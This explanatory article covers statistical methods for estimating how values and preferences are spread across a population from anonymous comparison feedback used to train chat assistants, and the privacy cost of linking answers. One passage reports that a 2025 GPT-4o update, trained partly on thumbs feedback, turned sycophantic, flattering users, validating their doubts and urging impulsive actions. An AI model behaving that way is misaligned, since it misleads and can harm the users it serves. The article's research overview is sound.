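# Learning how a population's values are distributed from anonymous feedback

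## What anonymous feedback contains and what one may want to learn from it

Developers train chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude partly on human judgements. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one (a pairwise comparison), or gives a single response a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Developers collect many of these judgements and often pool them without recording who gave which. They then use the pool to train one assistant for everybody, including people who would have picked the other response. Researchers in this area study how much one can learn from such a pool about how values differ across a population, and how much privacy people would lose if developers learned more.

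### How comparisons and ratings train a chat model

Most methods start from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired contests. As Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, recount, Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952. Each response has a utility, a number for how good people find it, and the chance of a choice depends on the gap between two utilities:

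P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u_A − u_B))

If two options have equal utility, each has an even chance of being chosen. A utility gap of 1 gives the better option a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Because these probabilities depend only on the gap, adding ten to every utility leaves them unchanged, so comparisons can never determine the absolute level of utility.

People have compared only some of the responses an assistant might give, so developers train a reward model, a neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and outputs an estimated utility. They adjust it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then uses these estimates to train the assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes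 how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with about 40 contractors. The contractors wrote good answers for the language model GPT-3 to imitate, then ranked its responses. OpenAI trained a reward model on these rankings, which covered some 33,000 prompts, and used reinforcement learning to shift the language model towards responses with a high estimated reward. This last step usually also penalises the model for drifting far from its starting point, because a model that drifts far enough will produce responses whose reward is overestimated.

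Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the ideal outcome of RLHF obeys a simple relation: the reward of a response y equals

β · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Here π(y) is the probability that the trained model produces y, π_ref(y) is the same probability before training, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. In a comparison of two responses to one prompt the extra term cancels. Developers can put the log-ratios straight into the Bradley-Terry formula and train the assistant on the choices themselves.

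According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company scores a model's responses during reinforcement learning with reward signals from several sources, and in April 2025 it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT.

Standard RLHF and DPO both fit a single set of utilities for everyone. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out that the basic formula assumes all annotators share one preference mechanism. Disagreement can then be explained only as noise. But if 73% of answers favour A, the data fit equally well whether everyone wavers between the options or 73% of people would pick A every time. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that trained reward models favoured one response about as decisively when annotators were split as when they agreed. Training on every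 individual label instead of the majority label did not fix this.

### Four targets

According to Liu and colleagues, the main statistical difficulty is deciding what to estimate, more than fitting a richer model. Four candidates recur, and a small example shows how they differ. A user asks whether to move a frail parent into a care home. Response A recommends the move for safety, and response B recommends keeping the parent at home. Suppose eight people judge the pair. Each picks the response with the higher utility, or tosses a coin if they find the two equal. The eight people might come from any of the following four populations.

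| Population | Utility of A minus utility of B | Expected vote share for A | Average | Spread (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All indifferent | eight people at 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Two camps | four at +2, four at −2 | 50% | 0 | 2 |
| Two small minorities | one at +4, one at −4, six at 0 | 50% | 0 | 2 |
| Mild majority | five at +1, three at −3 | 62.5% | −0.5 | 1.9 |

The vote share is the fraction of people who choose response A over response B. It shows which of the two a majority favours, and that is enough for many product decisions. With three or more responses, majority preferences can form a cycle (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A), which no set of Bradley-Terry utilities can reproduce.

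Average utility also counts how much people care. In the mild majority, A wins the vote but has the lower average utility, because the three people who dislike it lose more than the other five gain. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, argue that average utility is the natural goal when one assistant must serve everybody. In their example, one third of users strongly favour long summaries, another third strongly favour short ones, and the rest slightly favour medium length. Short and long tie for the highest average utility at 1.33, against 1 for medium. But medium narrowly beats each of them in pooled comparisons, and DPO trained on those comparisons ranks medium first, even though nobody strongly favours it.

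The spread of utilities measures conflict, so it distinguishes the indifferent population, where either response is acceptable, from the two camps, where any single response disappoints half the people. To choose a response, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, rank the options by average utility minus a multiple of the standard deviation. This lowers the rank of a response that most people like but the rest strongly dislike.

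Two camps and two small minorities match on all three of these numbers, so only the full value distribution tells them apart. The difference has practical weight. If everyone receives B, the worst-off person loses 2 in the two camps and 4 among the minorities, which matters to anyone who wants to protect people with unusual and strong needs. Personalisation looks different too. Suppose the developer lets people choose between A and B. Compared with giving everyone B, the average gain is 1 in the two camps and only 0.5 among the minorities. Ge and colleagues formalise this as picking a set of responses so that the average person's favourite within the set is as good as possible. (To serve one particular user well, a developer also needs some evidence about that user. The distribution only shows what kinds of user to expect.)

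Everything in the table except the vote share requires a common scale, on which one person's 4 means the same as another's. Choices alone don't provide such a scale, so researchers have to supply one. Ge and colleagues give every person's preferences the same overall strength. Shirali and colleagues apply a Bradley-Terry-type formula within each group of users, which treats more consistent choices as stronger preferences. Under this formula, someone who would pick A over B 95 times in 100 has a larger gap between the two options than someone who would pick A 73 times. Neither convention is obviously right, since people can be perfectly consistent about things that matter little to them.

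### Levels of linkage and two senses of "identify"

What a developer can hope to estimate depends heavily on whether the records show which answers came from the same person. There are four levels to distinguish, each illustrated with an invented row of data.

| Level | Example row |
|---|---|
| Unlinked | Care-home question: A over B |
| Two answers linked | One person. Care-home question: A over B. School-discipline question: D over C |
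| Pseudonymous | User 0386, age 34, Brazil. Care-home question: A over B. (Further rows carry the same code.) |
| Named | Ana Ribeiro, with her account details. Care-home question: A over B |

Real datasets differ in how closely they link responses to the people who gave them. Ge and colleagues describe preference data as typically lacking annotator identifiers, which leaves as little as one bit of information per person. HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, is a well-known example. *MixDPO* (2026) reports that it had about 115 annotators and that the release does not show who made which choice. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues introduced a pseudonymous dataset, PRISM, in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). It holds 8,011 conversations between 1,500 participants and 21 language models, and ties every rating to a coded ID and a detailed profile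 of the participant. The Community Alignment dataset has more data per person. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports 3,603 annotators in five countries, one of whom completed 249 conversations.

A dataset can also lose the links between one person's entries before it is released. When OpenAI assembled prompts for InstructGPT, it capped them at 200 per user ID and kept each user's prompts within a single split of the data. OpenAI therefore knew which prompts came from the same user, whether or not outsiders could tell.

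Statistics and privacy research use the word "identify" differently. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine its value, meaning that any two populations that would produce the same data must agree on that quantity. "Recoverable" is a safer word for this. In privacy research, to identify, or re-identify, is to find out who an anonymous record belongs to. Either can happen without the other, since an election count makes the vote share recoverable without exposing any voter, and a single named record exposes one person without determining anything about the population. The two goals of recovering population quantities and protecting anonymity conflict mainly when answers are linked, because a long series of answers under one code helps with both recovery and re-identification.

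*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) gives a clear example of a quantity that cannot be recovered. An interface forces each person to choose A or B, and the unlinked record shows a 50/50 split. Everyone may waver, half the people may always choose A and the other half B, or nobody may have a preference and people may choose at random because they have to pick something. These populations call for different responses from a developer, but they generate identical data. Any test that uses only such data to distinguish two of these populations will be wrong at least half the time for at least one of them, however large the sample.

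What one can learn from anonymous feedback can depend on what one assumes about the population. If everybody shares the same Bradley-Terry utilities, a vote share of 73% implies a utility gap of 1. Without that assumption, many different populations could produce the same 73%. Much of the dispute over anonymous feedback is about which such assumptions are reasonable.

### Choices between responses and people's values

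Even if a developer recovered everyone's utilities over chat responses, those utilities would still differ from people's values in the ordinary sense of what they consider important or right.

Feedback is limited by the responses people get to choose between. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from those its annotators express. If both responses in every pair rest on secular values, or both on traditional ones, no number of choices will show where people stand between the two. They found that what a dataset can measure depends a good deal on how its responses were generated. Participants in PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to talk with the model about something tied to their values. PRISM's responses came from many models and differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to engage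 with the topic. Community Alignment's researchers asked one model for four responses with diverse values, and those responses differed more in substance.

Even when responses differ in substance, it can be hard to tell why annotators preferred one. In Community Alignment, responses that stressed sustainability won 34 percentage points less often, after adjustment for length. The annotators may care little about the environment, or they may have asked for a holiday plan and not wanted a lecture. Preferences also depend on the setting. Movva and colleagues found that Reddit users reward jokes and informality, which annotators in HH-RLHF and PRISM mark down.

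Much disagreement has little to do with values. Zhang and colleagues examined two datasets in which several annotators judged each pair of responses, and found diverging preferences in 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other. They then classified the causes, allowing more than one per case. Verbosity played a part in 38% of the disagreements in the first dataset and 44% in the second, and unclear prompts in about a fifth of both. Refusals on safety grounds, which come closer to a moral question, played a part in 16% in the first and none in the second. A large spread of utilities may therefore reflect different tastes in length or formatting rather than different values.

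People's choices also don't closely match what they say they care about. Kirk and colleagues asked PRISM participants in a survey how much they cared about attributes such as factuality, creativity or the reflection of their values. After each conversation, the participants rated how much the same attributes had influenced their choice of response. The two sets of answers correlated only weakly. Kirk and colleagues suspect that the conversations, the models or the task design caused the mismatch, so the result doesn't show which set is closer to what people value.

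People giving thumbs ratings may reward what pleases them in the moment. The GPT-4o update that included the new thumbs signal made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after launch. Its early assessment was that several changes had together caused the problem, and that user feedback, which can favour agreeable responses, had probably made it worse. Small-scale tests before launch had suggested that users liked the new version.

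Researchers who use these methods tend to be cautious about what the output represents. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligned InstructGPT with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and did not claim to have aligned it with broader human values. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that optimising for preferences is not welfare analysis unless the learned reward has a structural interpretation, meaning a defensible account of how choices arise from people's interests. Shirali and colleagues advise against using a trained model to represent a population's preferences at all, even where the averaging is sound. This caution seems warranted, because in most of this literature "value distribution" means a distribution of utilities over chat responses. It bears on deeper values only where the responses express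 different values and people judge them by their own standards.

### Six positions on what to collect

Proposals for learning more from feedback, or for revealing less about the people who give it, fall into six groups. A developer could combine proposals from several of them.

- Developers can keep feedback unlinked, work with pooled vote shares and confine themselves to goals that those shares support.
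- They can link a few answers per person, without names, because some features of the value distribution are not recoverable from single answers.
- They can fit a mixture model, in which each person belongs to one of several unobserved groups with its own preferences.
- They can record a side signal along with each choice, such as stated strength, abstention or the response time that *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses to estimate a population's average preference.
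- They can add random noise under differential privacy, a guarantee that limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any output.
- They can leave raw data on people's devices or within organisations and collect only model updates, an arrangement known as federated learning.

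## The case for working with pooled vote shares

If a developer asks 1,000 randomly chosen people to judge the care-home pair once each, the fraction who choose A is an unbiased estimate of the vote share in the whole population, with a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points. Asking 100 people ten times each would usually give a worse estimate, because ten answers from one person mostly repeat the same opinion. Recording which answers came from the same person therefore adds nothing if the developer only wants the vote share. The estimate also needs no theory of utility, because it is valid whether people waver, hold firm views or choose at random.

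Privacy is the other attraction. Someone who steals a pool of unlinked votes may learn that somebody preferred A on the care-home question, but can't see what that person chose on forty other topics. (The wording of a prompt can still give its writer away, which is a separate problem.)

The estimate can be wrong for two reasons. One person may cast 200 of the votes, which nobody can detect once the developer has deleted the links between votes and accounts. The developer can prevent this by capping the votes per account before deleting those links. People who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down are also volunteers, who may differ from people who don't vote. This problem is harder to solve, and linking each person's votes wouldn't solve it.

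### What comparison data contain

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the records and not from any model of utility. For any two responses to a prompt they define

P(A preferred to B) = (frequency of A beating B) / (frequency of A beating B + frequency of B beating A)

which is the vote share under another name. They argue that this is the basic information in comparison data, however the choices came about.

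Pukdee and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training finds the set of utilities whose predicted vote shares come closest to the real ones, with more weight on pairs that appear more often. The predictions can match the real shares exactly only if those shares follow a strict pattern. If 60% of people choose A over B and 70% choose B over C, the Bradley-Terry formula requires about 78% to choose A over C, and a real population's choices may not fit. In tests with artificial data, after 131,072 comparisons, the predicted shares were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the data followed the pattern and 6.6 when they didn't. More data would keep shrinking the smaller error, but part of the larger one would remain. A developer who cares about vote shares therefore has some reason to predict them directly instead of deriving them from one utility scale.

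The choice of pairs matters as well as the number of votes. The same researchers trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of several public datasets and tested them on general-purpose prompts. A model trained on HH-RLHF ranked 74% of test pairs correctly, against 78% for one trained on SHP. HH-RLHF produced larger utility gaps, which should make ranking easier, but the model learned less from its comparisons about the kinds of response in the test.

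In practice a chat service rarely gets 1,000 votes on one pair. It gets one vote on each of a great many pairs, so it needs a model that predicts the share for a pair from its text. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, show how to train one. They work with autoraters, language models that judge responses in place of people. Developers usually train an autorater to name the winner. Li and colleagues instead had it state a probability p that a random member of the population would prefer response B, and rewarded it with

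1 − (p − y)²

where y is 1 if the one person who judged the pair chose B, and 0 otherwise. Suppose 70% of people would choose B. An autorater that states 0.7 earns 0.79 on average, and one that states 1 earns only 0.70. The true share always earns the most, so in theory one vote per pair is enough.

Li and colleagues also compared two ways to allocate 50,000 votes. One autorater learned from 50,000 pairs with a single vote each, and another from 5,000 pairs with ten votes each. With the language model Gemma-2-9B, the mean squared error in the predicted share was 0.076 for single votes and 0.097 for ten votes. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to collect one answer per person, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The two autoraters learned by different methods (reinforcement learning for single votes, imitation for averaged ones), so the extra pairs may not explain the whole gap.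 The "population" was another language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, playing randomly chosen personas. The one test with human judges measured agreement with the majority of three annotators, not the accuracy of predicted shares. The error of 0.076 is also large, since the typical prediction missed by more than 20 percentage points even after a generous allowance for noise in the ten-vote targets.

### Win rate as the central measure

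A model's win rate is the chance that a random person prefers its response to a rival's on a random prompt. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that this is the only way to evaluate a model that rests on preference data alone. They ask two things of any score. When there is only one prompt, one response from the model and one from the rival, the score should rise with the share of people who prefer the model's response. And when prompts or responses vary, each should count in proportion to how often it occurs. They prove that every score with both properties has the form

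average of h(share who prefer the model's response to the rival's)

where h is some increasing function and the average runs over prompts and over both models' responses. Taking h(s) = s gives the ordinary win rate. A popular alternative, which checks how well a model ranks a fixed set of response pairs, fails because the model may hardly ever produce those responses.

This supports the case for pooling votes, because the only preference data in a win rate are vote shares. If the Bradley-Terry formula holds, standard RLHF also maximises a form of win rate, based on the log-odds of each vote share, apart from its penalty for drifting from the starting model. DPO has the same ideal model as RLHF, but its training loss can improve while the win rate falls, because the loss covers only pairs in the dataset and the model may become more likely to produce bad responses that the dataset doesn't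 include. Zhang and Ranganath therefore recommend using win rate to decide which version of a DPO-trained model to keep.

Their experiments also suggest that knowing more about preferences doesn't always help. They used the same judge model to label the training data and score the results. Giving RLHF direct access to that judge, instead of a reward model estimated from the labels, didn't improve its results. Success in optimisation, rather than the accuracy of the preference information, predicted the final win rate.

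However, the theorem only establishes what one can say about a model from preference data without further assumptions, and a developer may have good grounds for making some. In the mild majority from the care-home table, A has the higher win rate but B has the higher average utility. Someone who thinks that strength of feeling should count has no reason to prefer the win rate just because it is easier to measure. The score also depends on the choice of h and of the rival, and neither can be determined from the votes.

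### How pooled training ranks responses

Developers who train a reward model on pooled votes are applying a voting rule, usually without having chosen one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that Bradley-Terry training on pooled data ranks responses by their Borda counts, assuming unlimited data, a fully flexible reward model and comparisons spread evenly over all pairs. A response's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. It corresponds to an old election method in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival they rank below it.

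The reason is fairly simple. When training has found the best utilities, the predicted vote shares of each response, added up over all its rivals, must equal the real ones:

sum of predicted shares for A against each rival = sum of actual shares for A against each rival

Raising A's utility raises every term on the left, so a response with a larger total on the right must have a higher utility. That total is the Borda count up to a constant.

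Borda count and average utility can rank responses differently. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers come mostly from well-off families. Most would rather see other content than information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. A chatbot trained on their pooled votes will tend to leave the grant out, which helps most customers slightly and badly hurts the few who need it. The two rankings agree if people's departures from the average are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for every response. This assumption is plausible when disagreement is mostly noise, but fails when some responses divide people more than others.

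Borda count has some merit even where it disagrees with average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it equals an average of percentiles, where each person's percentile for a response is the fraction of all responses they rank below it. Everyone's percentiles run from 0 to 1, so nobody has to supply a common scale for utilities. This also stops a small group with extreme preferences from dominating the result, which they accept could be dangerous under average utility. Whether limiting a small group's influence is desirable depends on the case, since it protects the majority from fanatics but also fails the low-income students.

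Borda count does give people a reason to lie. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, give an example with three options, where a first place earns two points and a second place one:

| Share of people | True ranking |
|---|---|
| 30% | A, B, C |
| 45% | B, A, C |
| 25% | C, A, B |

A wins with an average of 1.3 points, against 1.2 for B and 0.5 for C. If the 45% pretend to rank A last, A falls to 0.85, C rises to 0.95, and B wins. Unlinked records make this harder to catch, because nobody can see that the same people keep voting A down and B up.

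### What a predicted spread does and does not mean

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tried to get more than a ranking out of pooled votes. Their method, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of utilities instead of a single number. In one version the range is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the chance that a person chooses A over B is

Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

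where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations until these chances match the votes as closely as possible. A response with a large σ is one whose vote shares stay closer to 50% than its mean would suggest, against strong and weak rivals alike.

The spread represents hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's choices but isn't given to the reward model. Unlike a margin of error, it won't shrink to zero as votes accumulate. A large spread doesn't show that people have different values, because hidden context includes not only who is judging but also what instructions they had, what day it was, and inconsistency within one person.

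In their main experiment, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a model on the HH-RLHF comparisons, half from annotators who judged helpfulness and half from annotators who judged harmlessness, without labelling which was which. They then measured how much of the variation in utility the text of the responses could explain. When they modelled each response's utility as a bell curve, the figure was 89% for the helpfulness data alone, 77% for the harmlessness data alone and 53% for the mixture. The method had detected a real conflict, but it came from the annotators' different instructions rather than from differences between the annotators themselves.

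The spread still had a practical use. They collected prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers, and checked how often a reward model preferred the harmful response to a safe one. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture preferred the harmful response for 25% of the prompts. When they scored each response by the bottom 1% of its predicted range, the better version of the method did so for 13%, and its accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. A harmful answer that scores well on helpfulness and badly on harmlessness has a wide range, so using the bottom of that range gives it a low score.

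Votes on a single pair can't show how widely people's values are spread, because an indifferent population and two opposed camps both produce 50%. The formula gets the spread from comparing many responses with one another and from the assumed shape of the curves. It also assumes that a person's utility for A is independent of their utility for B. This is false in the two camps, where those who like the care home are exactly those who dislike the alternative. The predicted spread is useful for flagging responses that deserve a closer look, but it doesn't measure how far apart people are.

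### Bounding how many people favour each response

Kim and colleagues want an assistant to give each response roughly in proportion to how many people rank it first. If 51% of people prefer A and 49% prefer B, a model that maximises reward will always answer A, whereas their assistant would answer A 51% of the time. Vote shares are enough to achieve this when there are only two responses, but not when there are three or more, because pairwise votes don't determine how many people rank each response first.

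They do limit it. Anyone whose favourite is A will choose A over every rival, so the fraction of people whose favourite is A can't exceed A's lowest vote share against any rival. Suppose the care-home question has a third response, C, which recommends that the parent move in with the family. Two quite different populations could be answering:

| Population | Rankings | Favourites (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
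| Three equal groups | 1/3 rank A, B, C; 1/3 rank B, A, C; 1/3 rank C, A, B | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Two opposed groups | 2/3 rank A, B, C; 1/3 rank C, B, A | 2/3, 0, 1/3 |

In both cases, two thirds of people choose A over B, two thirds choose A over C, and two thirds choose B over C. The bounds are therefore the same. At most two thirds of people have A as their favourite, at most one third have B (since only one third choose B over A), and at most one third have C.

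Kim and colleagues turn the bounds into probabilities by dividing each by their total, here 4/3, so the assistant answers A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each. If the population consists of three equal groups, B and C each appear three quarters as often as strict proportion requires. If it consists of two opposed groups, A and C each appear three quarters as often as they should, and B appears a quarter of the time although nobody ranks it first. No method that uses only pairwise shares can be exactly proportional for both populations. But every response appears at least 1/(total of the bounds) times as often as strict proportion requires, which is 3/4 here, and a developer can calculate this figure from the votes.

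The guarantee can become weak when there are many options. If ten responses all tie at 50% against one another, the votes don't favour any of them, so the safest policy is to give each one 10% of the time. Yet half the people might rank one response first and the other half rank it last. That response should then appear 50% of the time, but it appears only 10% of the time, a fifth of its proportional amount. Kim and colleagues prove that for M responses, no method based on pairwise shares can guarantee more than 2/M of the proportional amount.

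Results can be better on real data. Kim and colleagues took 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films and sampled 100,000 pairwise votes from them. Under their method, even the worst-served film appeared 49% as often as strict proportionality required, while under RLHF some films that people ranked first never appeared. The method also resisted false votes much better than RLHF did when they chose a middling value for a parameter that trades proportionality for majority support. The gains were smaller when they trained a language model, with GPT-4.1 as the evaluators. In a test of friendly against unfriendly style, the worst-served group got 50% of its proportional amount, compared with 38% under DPO. In a test of answers for schoolchildren against answers for doctoral students, it got 14%, compared with 13% under DPO.

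Proportional answers suit fewer people, however. In the film test, the win rate against a random choice of film fell from 78% to 60%. A drop is expected. If 60% of people want A and 40% want B, an assistant that always answers A suits 60% of them. One that answers A 60% of the time, without knowing who is asking, suits 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%. Proportional answers may still be worthwhile where the aim is to keep minority views in circulation, but they do little for individual members of a minority, who still get the wrong answer most of the time.

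### Dependence on the alternatives shown

The main objection to ordinary training on pooled votes is that a Borda count depends on the competition. A response's average share against its rivals changes when the mix of rivals changes, even if nobody's opinion of anything does. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of user:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
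| Utility for type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Utility for type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average utility | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Suppose 2% of the responses in the data are response 3, and the rest are split equally between responses 1 and 2. DPO then ranks response 2 above response 1, in line with average utility. If response 3 makes up 4% instead, DPO ranks response 1 above response 2. More data won't fix this, since the calculation already assumes unlimited votes.

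An example with long, short and medium summaries shows that a mediocre option can win even when every option appears equally often. The third of users who love long summaries choose medium over long only 5% of the time. The other two thirds prefer medium to long by a utility gap of 1, so they choose it 73% of the time. Medium's pooled share is the average of 5%, 73% and 73%, or 50.3%. By symmetry, medium also gets 50.3% against short, so it has the highest Borda count.

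Shirali and colleagues used surveys by the American pollster Pew Research Center to test how often the mix of alternatives matters with real opinions. They took 1,519 questions with at least three possible answers and grouped respondents by party leaning. They estimated each group's utilities from how often it picked each answer, using a version of the Bradley-Terry formula for more than two options. They then calculated Borda counts with all answers equally common, and searched for another mix that would change the ranking without dropping any answer. Such a mix existed for 306 questions, or 20%. For 136 of them, about 9% of the total, a different mix could change which answer came first. In half of the 306 cases, shifting less than 23% of the weight from some answers to others was enough to change the ranking.

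One question asked how likely people were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The Borda winner was "not too likely", which none of the political groups put first, while "not at all likely" had the highest average utility. A moderate change in the mix of groups changed the Borda winner.

These figures can support either side. For four questions in five, no mix of alternatives could change the ranking, and Shirali and colleagues report that Borda count agreed with average utility in most cases. They suggest that the groups often gave similar answers. But sorting people only by party hides disagreement within each party, and finer groups might have produced more reversals. The survey respondents also didn't compare answers in pairs, so the votes are reconstructed. The test shows that the problem occurs outside contrived examples, but 20% is a poor guide to how often it occurs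 among chat responses.

A defender of pooled votes can reply that the fault lies in how developers combine the shares, not in the shares themselves. The fraction of people who choose A over B doesn't depend on how often C appears in other comparisons. A developer can weight all pairs equally, or state which rival a win rate refers to. The bounds of Kim and colleagues don't depend on how often each pair appears, provided every pair has enough votes. This answers the complaint about shifting mixtures, but it doesn't help the people who want long summaries, because the weights in that example are already equal. When a medium summary replaces a long one, each of them loses three times as much as each of the others gains, and Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that unlinked comparisons can't in general be used to measure such differences in strength.

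## The case that some answers must be linked

Suppose a developer asks a very large number of people to judge the care-home pair once each, and exactly half choose A. Everybody may be indifferent and choose A with probability 0.5. Alternatively, 75% of people may lean slightly towards A and choose it with probability 0.65, while the other 25% firmly prefer B and choose A with probability 0.05. The vote share is 50% in this case too, because 0.75 × 0.65 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.5.

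The best decision differs between the two populations. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a probability of 0.65 corresponds to a utility gap of +0.62 in A's favour, and a probability of 0.05 to a gap of −2.94. The average gap in the second population is therefore 0.75 × 0.62 − 0.25 × 2.94, or about −0.27, so B has the higher average utility. In the first population the average gap is zero, so A and B are equally good choices.

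If the developer puts the same question to each person twice, the populations come apart:

| Population | A both times | B both times | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All indifferent | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Mild majority for A, firm minority for B | 31.75% | 31.75% | 36.5% |

Even 200 people would probably be enough to see the difference. Indifferent people would give matching answers about 50% of the time, with a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, compared with 63.5% in the other population. The developer only needs to know that two answers came from the same person, not who that person is.

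The figure of −0.27 depends on the Bradley-Terry convention that more consistent choices reflect stronger preferences, because repeated answers show only how consistently each person chooses.

### Why more unlinked votes don't help

Shirali and colleagues proved that nobody can learn the ranking of responses by average utility from unlinked choices, even with only two responses and two types of people. More exactly, no algorithm can beat random guessing by a fixed margin for every population if the number of votes it receives depends only on the average utilities and the required accuracy. The result covers any model in which the chance of choosing one response over another changes continuously with the gap in their utilities, so replacing Bradley-Terry with another such model doesn't avoid the problem.

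Reversing the example above gives a simple version of the argument. Now 75% of people choose A with probability 0.35 and 25% choose it with probability 0.95. The vote share is still 50%, but the average gap is +0.27, so A should come first. Any method that works from unlinked votes receives the same data from both populations, so if it correctly ranks B first for the original population, it wrongly ranks B first for this one.

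One proof by Shirali and colleagues dilutes the votes of a population in which A has the higher average utility. If one person in a hundred has their utilities multiplied by 100 and everyone else becomes indifferent, the averages stay the same, but 99% of the votes become random. Doing the same with one person in a million, and multiplying by a million, brings the votes even closer to pure chance. An algorithm that needed only a fixed number of votes would have to pick A from practically random data. It would also have to pick B from practically the same data if the original population had favoured B.

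The reversed example requires only ordinary preferences, so it avoids a fair objection to the dilution proof, which is that nobody cares a million times more than average about a chatbot's answer.

Shirali and colleagues also showed that developers can't use unlinked votes to measure how much people disagree. The result applies to M-estimators, a class that includes maximum likelihood and most other methods in practical use. An M-estimator penalizes each candidate value for how badly it fits each record, then chooses the value with the lowest total penalty. When every record holds one vote from one unknown person, a candidate's average penalty over many records depends only on the vote shares, so two populations with the same shares lead to the same estimate. In the example, the variance of the utility gap is 0 if everybody is indifferent and about 2.4 in the divided population, so no M-estimator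 can estimate both correctly.

The ranking can still be recovered under some assumptions. For example, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) show in *The Sign Estimator* that if utilities are spread symmetrically around their mean, the response that wins the vote also has the higher average utility. The divided population doesn't meet this condition, because a small minority has a strong preference while most people have only a mild one.

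### What a second answer shows

Saravanan and colleagues worked out how much each kind of record can reveal about a single question, without using Bradley-Terry or any other utility formula. They allow for people who have no real preference and toss a coin because the interface demands a choice. Each person has a direction, which is their chance of preferring A minus their chance of preferring B, and runs from −1 to +1. Three numbers then describe the population:

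- μ, the average direction
- τ, the variance of direction from person to person, which measures lasting disagreement
- α, the proportion of answers that hide the lack of a preference

Unlinked forced choices determine μ exactly, since the vote share for A is (1 + μ)/2. They leave the other two free to take any values that satisfy

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

For example, a vote share of 70% means that μ is 0.4. Up to 60% of people might then have no preference, because the share would also be 70% if 40% always chose A and 60% tossed a coin. At a share of 95%, at most a tenth of the answers can be coin tosses, and lasting disagreement can't exceed 0.19 on a scale that goes up to 1. The ambiguity is therefore worst for close votes, where a developer most needs to know whether people are divided or just don't mind.

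A second answer from the same person removes part of this ambiguity. Score a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, and call one person's two scores Y₁ and Y₂. Then

τ = average of (Y₁ × Y₂) − (average of Y)²

which is the covariance of the two answers. The reasoning is short. If a person's two answers are independent draws, each with that person's direction as its average, their product averages to the square of the direction. Averaging over everybody gives the mean squared direction, and subtracting the square of the mean leaves the variance. In the divided population the product is +1 for 63.5% of people and −1 for 36.5%, which averages to 0.27. The average score is zero, so τ is 0.27.

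Equivalently, two different people disagree more often than one person disagrees with themselves, and the gap between those two rates is exactly τ/2. In the example, where τ is 0.27, two different people disagree 50% of the time and one person's two answers disagree 36.5% of the time, a gap of 13.5 points.

Repeated forced choices still can't distinguish people who waver from people who have no preference. For that, Saravanan and colleagues add an option to abstain, and take α to be the fraction who use it. Three ways of producing a 50/50 vote show why a developer may want both:

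| Population | Votes for A | Same answer twice | Abstain when allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always choose A, half always B | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

They tested this with artificial data built to match the theory. Their decision rule had to recommend treating disagreement as noise, personalising the assistant, or asking people for more information. With single votes, it did little better than chance. Adding repeat votes let it identify the cases that called for personalisation, and adding abstentions let it identify those that called for more information. It needed both to get all three recommendations right.

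Saravanan and colleagues suggest keeping unlinked votes as the main source of data and collecting linked repeat answers from only a small subset of people. If the vote share is already well known, 400 people who answer twice are enough to estimate τ with a standard error of at most about 0.05. The privacy loss is also very small when both answers concern the same question, because someone who steals the records learns only that an unnamed person chose A twice or changed their mind.

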